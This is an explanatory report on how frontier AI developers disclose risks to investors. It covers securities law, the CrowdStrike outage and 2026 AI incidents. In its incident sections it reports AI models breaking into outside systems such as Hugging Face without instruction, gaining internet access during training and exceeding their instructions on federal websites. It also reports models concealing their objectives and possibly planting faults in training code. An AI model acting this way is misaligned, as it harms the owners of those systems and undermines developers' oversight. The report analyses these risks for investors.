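# Investor risks of frontier AI developers and how they are disclosed

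## What companies must tell investors about risk

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind) and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Shareholders in these companies can lose money for ordinary reasons, such as customers leaving or a competitor charging less. They can also lose money if a model does damage, someone uses a model to do damage, or a government orders the company to withdraw a model from sale.

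United States securities law deals with such risks mainly through disclosure. Under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company may sell very risky shares to the public if it describes the risk truthfully. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that administers both acts, reviews the documents but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that telling buyers otherwise is a crime.

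### The filing forms and Item 105

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time usually files a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which buyers are supposed to use to make their decision. The prospectus describes the business, its risks and the planned use of the money, and includes audited accounts. The company can amend the filing, often several times, until the SEC declares it effective. It cannot complete any sales before then.

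After listing, a company must keep reporting to investors. Its annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts and an updated section on risk. For each of the other three quarters, it files Form 10-Q, which must include material changes to those risks. It must also file Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days, after any event on a fixed list, such as a bankruptcy, a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, or the departure of a chief executive. In July 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the list, and most companies had to report them from that December. The list does not include AI model failures, so a developer must report one on Form 8-K only if it also falls under a listed category, and may otherwise report it voluntarily.

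Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the non-financial parts of a filing, requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment "speculative or risky". Each risk factor needs its own subheading and an explanation of how it affects the company or the shares. The version in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* also requires plain English and puts the section directly after the prospectus summary. The rule discourages risks that could apply to any company, such as a recession or the loss of key staff. A company that includes them must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the text in myctrl.tools' *17 CFR 229.105(b)* requires a summary of no more than two pages near the front.

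Until 9 November 2020, Item 105 required companies to disclose the "most significant" risk factors. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) replaced that phrase with "material". The SEC wanted filings to be easier to read, with less repetition and less immaterial information. According to the National Law Review, the SEC expected risk sections to become more specific to each company and possibly shorter.

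*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the document. They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO prospectus. A company with many unfamiliar risks needs more room to describe them, but a company that fears lawsuits over omissions also has a reason to write at length. The page count doesn't show which reason explains the length, so it isn't enough to conclude that the 2020 reform failed.

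### What counts as material

Nearly all of these duties depend on the word "material", and its meaning comes from two decisions of the Supreme Court.

*TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned a document that TSC sent its shareholders before they voted on selling the company to its largest shareholder. Northway, another shareholder, complained that the document left out facts about how much control the buyer already had. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, since companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important.

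The model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies this standard to what a company says and what it leaves out. An omission is material if the missing fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information that a reasonable investor took into account. Jurors must judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement, so a risk does not become material merely because it later came true. The standard is awkward to apply to events that have not yet happened, as Terrell (2021) notes in *Materiality in Review*, a guide for practising lawyers.

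The second decision dealt with that difficulty. Basic Inc., an industrial company, was in merger talks with Combustion Engineering and publicly denied it three times in 1977 and 1978. After the companies announced the merger in December 1978, shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. They claimed that the denials had held the share price down, according to NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*. One question was whether the talks were material while they could still fail. Some courts had used a fixed rule that merger talks were not material until the parties agreed on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Basic v Levinson* (1988). It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable the event is and how much it would affect the company, and that courts must weigh the two case by case.

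An invented example shows how the test can turn intuition around. Suppose that a developer is worth $100 billion and faces two possible losses in the coming year:

| Possible loss | Probability | Size | Probability × size | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious failure forces the developer to withdraw its main model | 2% | $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.2% |
| The developer pays to settle a contract dispute | 90% | $20 million | $18 million | 0.018% |

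The first loss is material even though it will probably not happen. Its expected cost is about 67 times that of the second, and a reasonable investor who learned of it might well pay less for the shares or buy fewer. The second loss is almost certain, but it is not material here because it is smaller than the change in the company's market value on an ordinary day. It could be material to a smaller company. For a business worth $200 million, the same dispute would have an expected cost of 9% of its value, and its investors would certainly want to know.

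The Court spoke of balancing probability and magnitude, though lawyers and students often describe the test as multiplying them, as NYU Law does. Multiplication can mislead about both large and small losses. It treats a 2% chance of losing $60 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.2 billion, and few investors with much of their savings in the company would agree. Small sums can also matter because of what they reveal. In a 1999 staff bulletin, the SEC warned accountants against relying only on a rule of thumb that ignored errors below 5%, because a minor amount may conceal something like an unlawful payment. If the $20 million dispute had exposed a fault in the developer's main product, the answer in the example would change.

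Estimating the probability is a harder problem for frontier AI. Lawyers have seen many contract disputes and can estimate the odds of another, but nobody has a comparable record for serious failures of frontier models, and the 2% above is made up. At 0.01%, the expected loss would be $6 million, less than that of the dispute, so the result can depend on a number that nobody can measure well. *Basic* offers some help. To judge how likely the merger had been, the Court looked at signs of how seriously the company took it, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would probably be its internal test results and what its board did about them, although no court seems to have settled the point.

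A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. For listed companies, that duty comes largely from the forms they must file with the SEC, which private companies do not have to file.

### Why private developers could say less

Until 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had published a prospectus, although investors had put tens of billions of dollars into them. This was lawful because the Securities Act of 1933 exempts private placements, in which a company sells shares to a limited class of buyers, mostly institutions and wealthy individuals. The theory is that these buyers can demand information and refuse to invest if they do not get it. They negotiate what information they receive, and it usually stays confidential.

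A company must report continuously under the 1934 act once it lists on an exchange or sells shares through a registration statement. A company that has done neither must also report if it has more than $10 million in assets and a large number of shareholders. From 1964 the shareholder threshold was 500. Google and Facebook both reached it before they went public, in 2004 and 2012, because they had paid so many employees in shares.

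The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 raised this threshold to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (people and institutions above certain levels of income or wealth). It also stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. An investment fund generally counts as one holder, however many people have money in it, so a company can now grow almost without limit before the rule applies. Supporters argued that reporting was expensive and kept young companies from growing. That argument fits a firm with 50 employees better than Anthropic, which still had no public prospectus when it announced a private round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion on 28 May 2026.

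The act also let "emerging growth companies", initially those with under $1 billion in annual revenue, submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially. Anthropic is too large to qualify, but in 2017 the SEC's staff opened confidential review to companies of any size. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to large investors. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft on 1 June and made its filing public on 26 October, 23 days before it set its share price.

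Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, covers the sale of any security, including those of private companies. In 2018, the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which was never listed, with raising more than $700 million through false statements about its technology. The rule bans both lies and half-truths, but it does not require a company to raise a subject in the first place. A private developer that did not tell its investors about a dangerous test result would generally not have broken the rule, unless the result made something it did tell them misleading.

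### Who has filed

Two frontier developers went public in 2026, and a third started the process but stopped. The table's amounts for SpaceX come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The amounts for Anthropic come from its notices of 18 and 20 November.

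| | SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public prospectus | May 2026 | 26 October 2026 | None |
| First day of trading | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Put off to 2027 |
| Price per share | $135 | $83 | – |
| Raised at first | $75 billion | $81.3 billion | – |
| Raised with the underwriters' extra shares | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion | – |

A buyer of SpaceX shares is investing in much more than an AI developer. xAI absorbed the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines the accounts of xAI, X, and the rocket and satellite business. The filing therefore lists the risks of AI models among others. The same is true of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has filed annual reports since its listing in 2004.

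Anthropic, whose only business is AI, kept revising its prospectus until shortly before its public offering. An amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results and, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), new text on AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them, and existing shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds. At that price the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day just above $97, up 17%, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows.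 Alongside the public sale, Anthropic privately sold a further $26.0 billion of non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (overfeed.news, 2026). Holders of that class are mainly its business partners.

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him on the work left to do on safety and alignment and on how the industry and governments can cooperate. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that he did not blame the markets. OpenAI was still private in early December, so the public saw only fragments of what it told its investors about risk.

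Written disclosure matters more than usual at SpaceX and Anthropic, the two companies that did list, because their new shareholders have little other influence. Elon Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes in SpaceX after the offering. At Anthropic, a company belonging to the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders who dislike how either company handles a risk can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote its management. Both companies' first annual reports are due in early 2027.

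Anthropic's risk factors, as Mills describes them, range from "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to paying for data centres that stand half idle. That range includes incidents, in which a developer's own model or system fails without any user meaning harm. An incident may involve misalignment, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The range also includes catastrophic misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause mass harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Such harm could cost more than the whole company is worth, and human extinction, the extreme case, would leave no investors to compensate. Governments can restrict a model or stop its release, and customers, authors and victims can sue. Developers have also promised years in advance to spend enormous sums on computing power, often with a few partners on whom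 they depend, and some have made safety commitments that could oblige them to hold back a product they need to sell.

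## Risk in a conventional software business

Software companies have always sold products with faults, and their shareholders have rarely paid much for the damage. A conventional software business sells programs or online services whose behaviour its engineers specify. It has several ways to limit the cost of a failure or pass it to someone else. CrowdStrike, a listed cybersecurity company in Texas, had most of the usual protections in place in July 2024, when it caused one of the largest computer outages on record.

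### How software companies limit their losses

The first protection is the licence. In its standard terms, CrowdStrike promises that its products will work substantially as documented. If one does not, CrowdStrike must try to fix it or else end the licence and refund the fee for the unused period. It disclaims all other warranties, including those the law would otherwise add to a sale, such as fitness for a particular purpose. It also tells customers not to use its software for aircraft navigation, life support or anything else where a failure could kill someone.

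A separate clause limits damages. Customers cannot recover lost profits, revenue or data, even if CrowdStrike could have foreseen the loss. For most other losses, they can recover no more than their fees for the product over the subscription term. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for three years and a failure costs it $10 million. It can recover at most $300,000, and probably less, because much of the loss will be lost revenue. Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer, told Business Insider that customers on these terms could not expect more than a refund. Most cybersecurity vendors exclude or cap such damages, according to Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer quoted by Security Management.

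Vendors can defend these caps by arguing that a customer knows better than the vendor what an hour of downtime would cost it. The customer can buy insurance or pay for backup systems, while a vendor that covered all its customers' lost income would have to charge far more. But only the vendor can test an update before sending it out, and it has less reason to test carefully if its customers will bear most of the damage.

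Customers who want more than the contract allows may try to sue in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs such as negligence. The economic loss rule often stops them, because it generally bars negligence claims by someone who has lost only money, with no injury and no damage to other property. If a faulty program shuts down a shop's tills for a day, for example, the shop must rely on its contract to recover the lost sales. The rule does not stop a worker from suing when a faulty program causes a machine to injure them.

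Courts use the rule to hold customers to the bargains they made and to prevent one mistake from creating a claim for everyone who lost business as a result, such as every restaurant in an airport when flights stop. States differ on the exceptions, but many allow a claim if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of the contract.

Companies that host other people's posts have a further protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A social network such as X could hardly operate without this protection, though CrowdStrike has little need of it. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user posted ads for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and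 sued America Online for being slow to remove the posts, but he lost in 1997 because of Section 230. The protection does not extend to federal crimes, intellectual property claims or material that the company itself helped to create, and lawyers dispute whether it covers what an AI model writes.

Insurance covers part of the remaining risk. Errors-and-omissions insurance pays when a customer claims that a vendor's faulty product or service caused a financial loss. Cyber insurance pays mainly for the policyholder's own costs after an attack or system failure, including lost income. Insurers can price both because they have many past claims to study and most failures affect only one or a few policyholders at a time.

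Software companies can also repair a defect in every copy of a program at once by sending out a patch over the internet. They may need only a few hours and can spread the cost over millions of users, whereas a carmaker has to recall each car to fix a faulty brake. Patches also shift responsibility to the customer. For example, CrowdStrike's warranty does not cover a fault that persists because the customer failed to install an update.

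### The risk factors in CrowdStrike's annual report

The 10-K that CrowdStrike filed in March 2026 begins its risk factors with a summary of 22 risks. More than half concern ordinary commercial problems, such as slow sales, strong competitors and customers who do not renew. Two concern losing or failing to hire staff, the kind of general risk that Item 105 discourages companies from listing. Others cover defects, cyberattacks on the company, privacy law, patent claims and dependence on data centres run by other companies, such as Amazon Web Services. None of the risks in the summary concerns mass deaths or a government order to withdraw the main product.

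CrowdStrike lists the outage first. It reports that some customers postponed purchases or left, that competitors used the outage to approach others, and that it gave discounts and free extensions to keep customers. It also expects its insurance not to cover the full cost. An investor learns much more from these details than from the general warning about defects further down the list, but CrowdStrike could write them only after the outage.

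### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small configuration update for Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update relied on a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. The update had passed CrowdStrike's validation checks, as Gizmodo reports.

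CrowdStrike could send fixes to every copy of Falcon at once, and the same system spread the faulty update. About 8.5 million computers had crashed by the time the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Many could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

The outage disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. One estimate cited by Gizmodo put the cost to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel.

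United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights and had a covered loss of $113.7 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). It had to bear the first $50 million. United says that seven insurers paid their shares of the rest and that an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, Homesite replied that third parties had already compensated United in full. An insurer that pays a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, but it generally has only its customer's rights, so a damage cap in the customer's contract also limits what the insurer can recover.

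CrowdStrike's own costs were much smaller. Its legal and other expenses from the outage, after insurance, were $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. CrowdStrike reported another $18.1 million for the quarter to April 2026. The total, about $196 million, is less than 4% of the estimated loss to Fortune 500 companies, but excludes lost sales and the discounts CrowdStrike gave to keep customers. The company also offered settlements to some customers, but described the amounts as immaterial and expected insurance to cover them entirely.

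The outage hurt shareholders mainly by lowering the share price. CrowdStrike's shares closed at $343 the day before the outage, fell 11% on the day of the outage and closed at $218 on 2 August. That drop removed about $30 billion from the company's market value, roughly 150 times the outage expenses it has reported since. Technology shares in general also fell in those weeks, so the outage does not explain the whole drop. Investors probably feared that customers would leave and that courts would set the damage caps aside.

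So far, neither fear has come true on a large scale. The shares were back above their pre-outage price by November 2024. In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. put the company's value at about $235 billion, up from about $83 billion before the outage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue had grown 28% in a year. CrowdStrike might have grown faster without the outage, but the outage clearly did not ruin the company.

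CrowdStrike has also won most of the lawsuits:

| Who sued | Main complaint | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, as a class | CrowdStrike made misleading statements to investors | Court dismissed the case in January 2026; nobody appealed |
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors and officers breached their duties | Courts dismissed the cases in March and April 2026 |
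| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | Court dismissed the case in June 2025; appeals court agreed in May 2026 |
| Delta | Gross negligence, computer trespass and breach of contract | Both sides still gathering evidence |

The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no contractual cap limited their damages. Their suit failed because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state claims of this kind, as Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* explains. That defence would not help a vendor whose failure had stranded hospital patients. CrowdStrike still faced requests for information from the Justice Department and the SEC about both the outage and how it recorded revenue from certain customers.

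Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike, filed in Georgia in October 2024, is the main test of the contractual protections. Delta claimed more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses and also sought punitive damages. CrowdStrike answered that Delta could not turn a breach of contract into a series of tort claims, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*. It did not ask the court to dismiss the contract claim, for which it could rely on the cap. Delta replied that CrowdStrike had broken duties that did not depend on the contract, according to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*.

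In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike go ahead. Delta says that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer, and that Delta had opted out of automatic updates. At this stage the judge had to decide only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

Gross negligence is a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. Courts in many states, including Georgia, generally refuse to let a contract excuse it, so proving it could help Delta escape the cap. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to hold and limit any payment to "single-digit-millions of dollars", under 2% of Delta's claim. The judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.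 CrowdStrike also says Delta recovered slowly because the airline had old computer systems and refused help.

CrowdStrike could afford even a complete defeat. A payment of $500 million would be about a tenth of its revenue in its last full financial year, but only 0.2% of its market value in November 2026. If the liability caps then failed for other customers too, and CrowdStrike had to pay the whole $5.4 billion, that would be about 2% of the same market value. In 2024, when the company was worth much less, it would have been between 6% and 7%. Conventional software can do enormous damage to other people, but in this case the damage was less than the market value of the company that caused it.

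### Five questions to ask of each risk

The same questions can be put to every risk that a frontier developer faces:

1. **What event triggers the loss?** It could be a fault in the product, a deliberate act by a user, a government order or a fall in demand. CrowdStrike's engineers traced their failure to a specific mismatch in the code, which made it possible to repair the fault and test for it in future.
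2. **How does the loss reach shareholders?** A company may have to pay damages or fines, but it may also lose customers or have to issue new shares to raise money, which leaves existing holders with a smaller part of the business.
3. **How large can it be?** The useful comparison is with the company's value and the cash it can raise. A loss that CrowdStrike could absorb in 2026 might have bankrupted it ten years earlier.
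4. **Can contract or insurance shift it?** A damage cap binds only the people who agreed to it, and insurers may exclude a risk, limit what they pay or dispute the claim.
5. **What can an investor see beforehand?** Before July 2024, anyone could read CrowdStrike's standard licence and its general warnings about defects. Investors would have learned more from knowing that it did not release this type of update in stages, starting with a small group of customers. CrowdStrike promised to do so only after the outage.

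## Failures of the developer's own models and systems

An incident is a failure in which no user intends harm, including when a model acts outside its intended limits. A criminal who uses a model to write malware is misusing it, even if the model works as designed. A lawsuit or a new rule may follow an incident, but any loss it causes is separate, with its own size and timing. Many incidents lead to neither, and authors can sue over training data even when no model has failed.

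Some incidents involve misalignment, and others come from ordinary human mistakes. In early August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

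Although the cause of the intrusions makes little difference to the people whose systems the models entered, it matters to shareholders. A company can fix a badly configured test in days, but nobody has a fully reliable way to correct a model's aims.

### Where incidents happen

Failures that occur while customers are using a model most resemble faults in conventional software. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, which xAI blamed on a faulty change to the system behind it. Both companies could undo the change quickly, and the damage was mainly to their reputations. The potential harm is greater when customers use agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a company's database to carry out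 tasks on their own. An agent can delete records before anyone notices, and how much the customer can recover from the developer then depends on the same kind of damage cap that protects CrowdStrike.

Frontier developers give unreleased models real tools and work, so a model can cause harm inside the company before release. This risk has no close equivalent in conventional software, where an unreleased program rarely harms anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

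A thief could also copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Although the thief means harm, the theft counts as an incident because it starts with a failure of the developer's security. What the thief then does with the model is misuse. Anyone with the weights and enough processors can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot patch or recall the copy.

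In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta started sharing them with researchers. Meta lost little, because it made its money from advertising and later gave newer versions away. A company that makes its money by selling access to its best model would lose far more, though a stolen model loses value quickly when better ones appear every few months.

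### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

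OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI had also decided on 7 August that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework and therefore needed the strictest security. The company wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount.

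OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and introduced an internal process for reporting them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

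The public learned of the pause around 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer. In a case involving the SEC, the agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. On 28 September the company also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

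### What a pause costs

The September incident has no known outside victim, but it could still cost OpenAI's investors money.

Delay is probably the largest cost. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so Anthropic's give a better idea of the scale. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model raised revenue by 10% from the day of its release, an 11-day delay would cost a developer with Anthropic's revenue about $200 million, and a three-month delay would cost about $1.7 billion. The 10% is invented, and the true cost depends heavily on competitors, because customers who would have waited two weeks may leave if another company releases a better model in the meantime.

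A developer also pays for computing power when it sits unused. Rijo attributes Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to $5 billion of short-term compute, which comes to about $54 million a day. If all of that capacity were idle for 11 days, Anthropic would waste about $600 million, slightly more than the quarter's operating loss.

A real pause should waste much less, because a developer can use many of the same processors for something else. In early September, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI could have served those customers with capacity freed by a pause, if it could switch that capacity over quickly enough. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted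 resources towards safety after the July incident.

New controls cost less than the pause at first, but their cost continues after it ends. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of processors could run about a sixth less of that activity, since 100 units of work would need 120 units of capacity. The percentage varies widely between jobs, and the estimate doesn't cover everything OpenAI does with its processors.

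False alarms also delay training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause a run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert. By November OpenAI was training models without an internet connection and could stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the run would have to wait while staff write and check the documents.

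Like OpenAI, Anthropic reassigned staff as well as processors. After its own incidents, it transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Contracts and insurance offer little protection against these costs. A cap on damages does not help when nobody is claiming damages, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a shutdown that the company ordered itself. But the controls may save money overall if they prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Investors can reasonably take a pause as evidence that management was willing to stop and that the safeguards had not worked as planned.

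### Models that write their developer's code

Anthropic has described a further risk from using its models internally. Its engineers now deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude, its main family of models, writes 80% of the company's code, according to a headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

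In its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic says its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". It warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of ...", or leave models running outside the company's intended controls.

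A model could introduce a fault into the software Anthropic uses to train or test models, either by mistake or because it is misaligned. If reviewers miss the fault, the next model would be trained or tested on the faulty system, and Anthropic might then give that model more of the work. If staff discover the fault a year later, they may have to recheck everything that depended on it, including safety results already published, whereas CrowdStrike had to trace only one mismatch in one update.

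Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change to its code. The Next Web reports that, in a test on past failures of claude.ai, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That makes it a useful extra check, but people and other tests would still have to find the rest. The test also covered ordinary bugs, whereas a misaligned model writing code might deliberately hide a fault. A reviewer from the same family of models could also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. According to Mills, Anthropic also warns that its models may work faster than human reviewers can follow.

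Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result".

An invented calculation shows why this matters to an investor. Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious hidden flaw and that the tests never raise a false alarm:

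| Share of flawed models that the tests catch | Chance that a model which passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |

The developer could announce the same clean result in both cases, but the remaining risk is almost five times as large in the second. Under *Basic*, a company must therefore weigh a probability that it estimates partly from tests it expects to become less reliable.

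Anthropic publishes its risk estimate in words rather than numbers. In an earlier risk report, it considered models that write large amounts of critical code for powerful organisations and might take advantage of that position, and it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August 2026 the company raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Investors can see that the estimate rose, but not by how much. "Low" could mean 0.1% or 3%, and for a company worth $1.5 trillion the difference in expected loss would be very large.

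Readers of the prospectus disagree about how frank it is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Anthropic names very serious outcomes without indicating how likely it thinks they are. Mowshowitz (2026) also says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to build models that improve their successors, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, the company cannot easily reduce the risk by giving the coding back to people.

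An incident at one developer may also hurt the others. After CrowdStrike's outage, competitors approached its customers. However, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage Anthropic's business. Customers might then distrust all frontier models, and a government might restrict them all. Buying shares in several frontier developers would therefore protect an investor less than diversification usually does.

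### How share prices respond

Economists usually measure the effect of bad news on a company's share price with an event study. They estimate how the price would have moved without the news, often from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from the actual change. For example, CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day of its outage while the Nasdaq Composite fell about 0.8%, so a simple estimate of the outage's effect that day is a loss of about 10%.

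Researchers have measured many times how share prices react to security breaches. Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan found in 2004 that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing an internet security breach. No comparable study seems to exist for incidents at frontier AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price to react to the incidents of summer 2026. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet are publicly traded, but they also have large businesses that an AI incident would barely affect.

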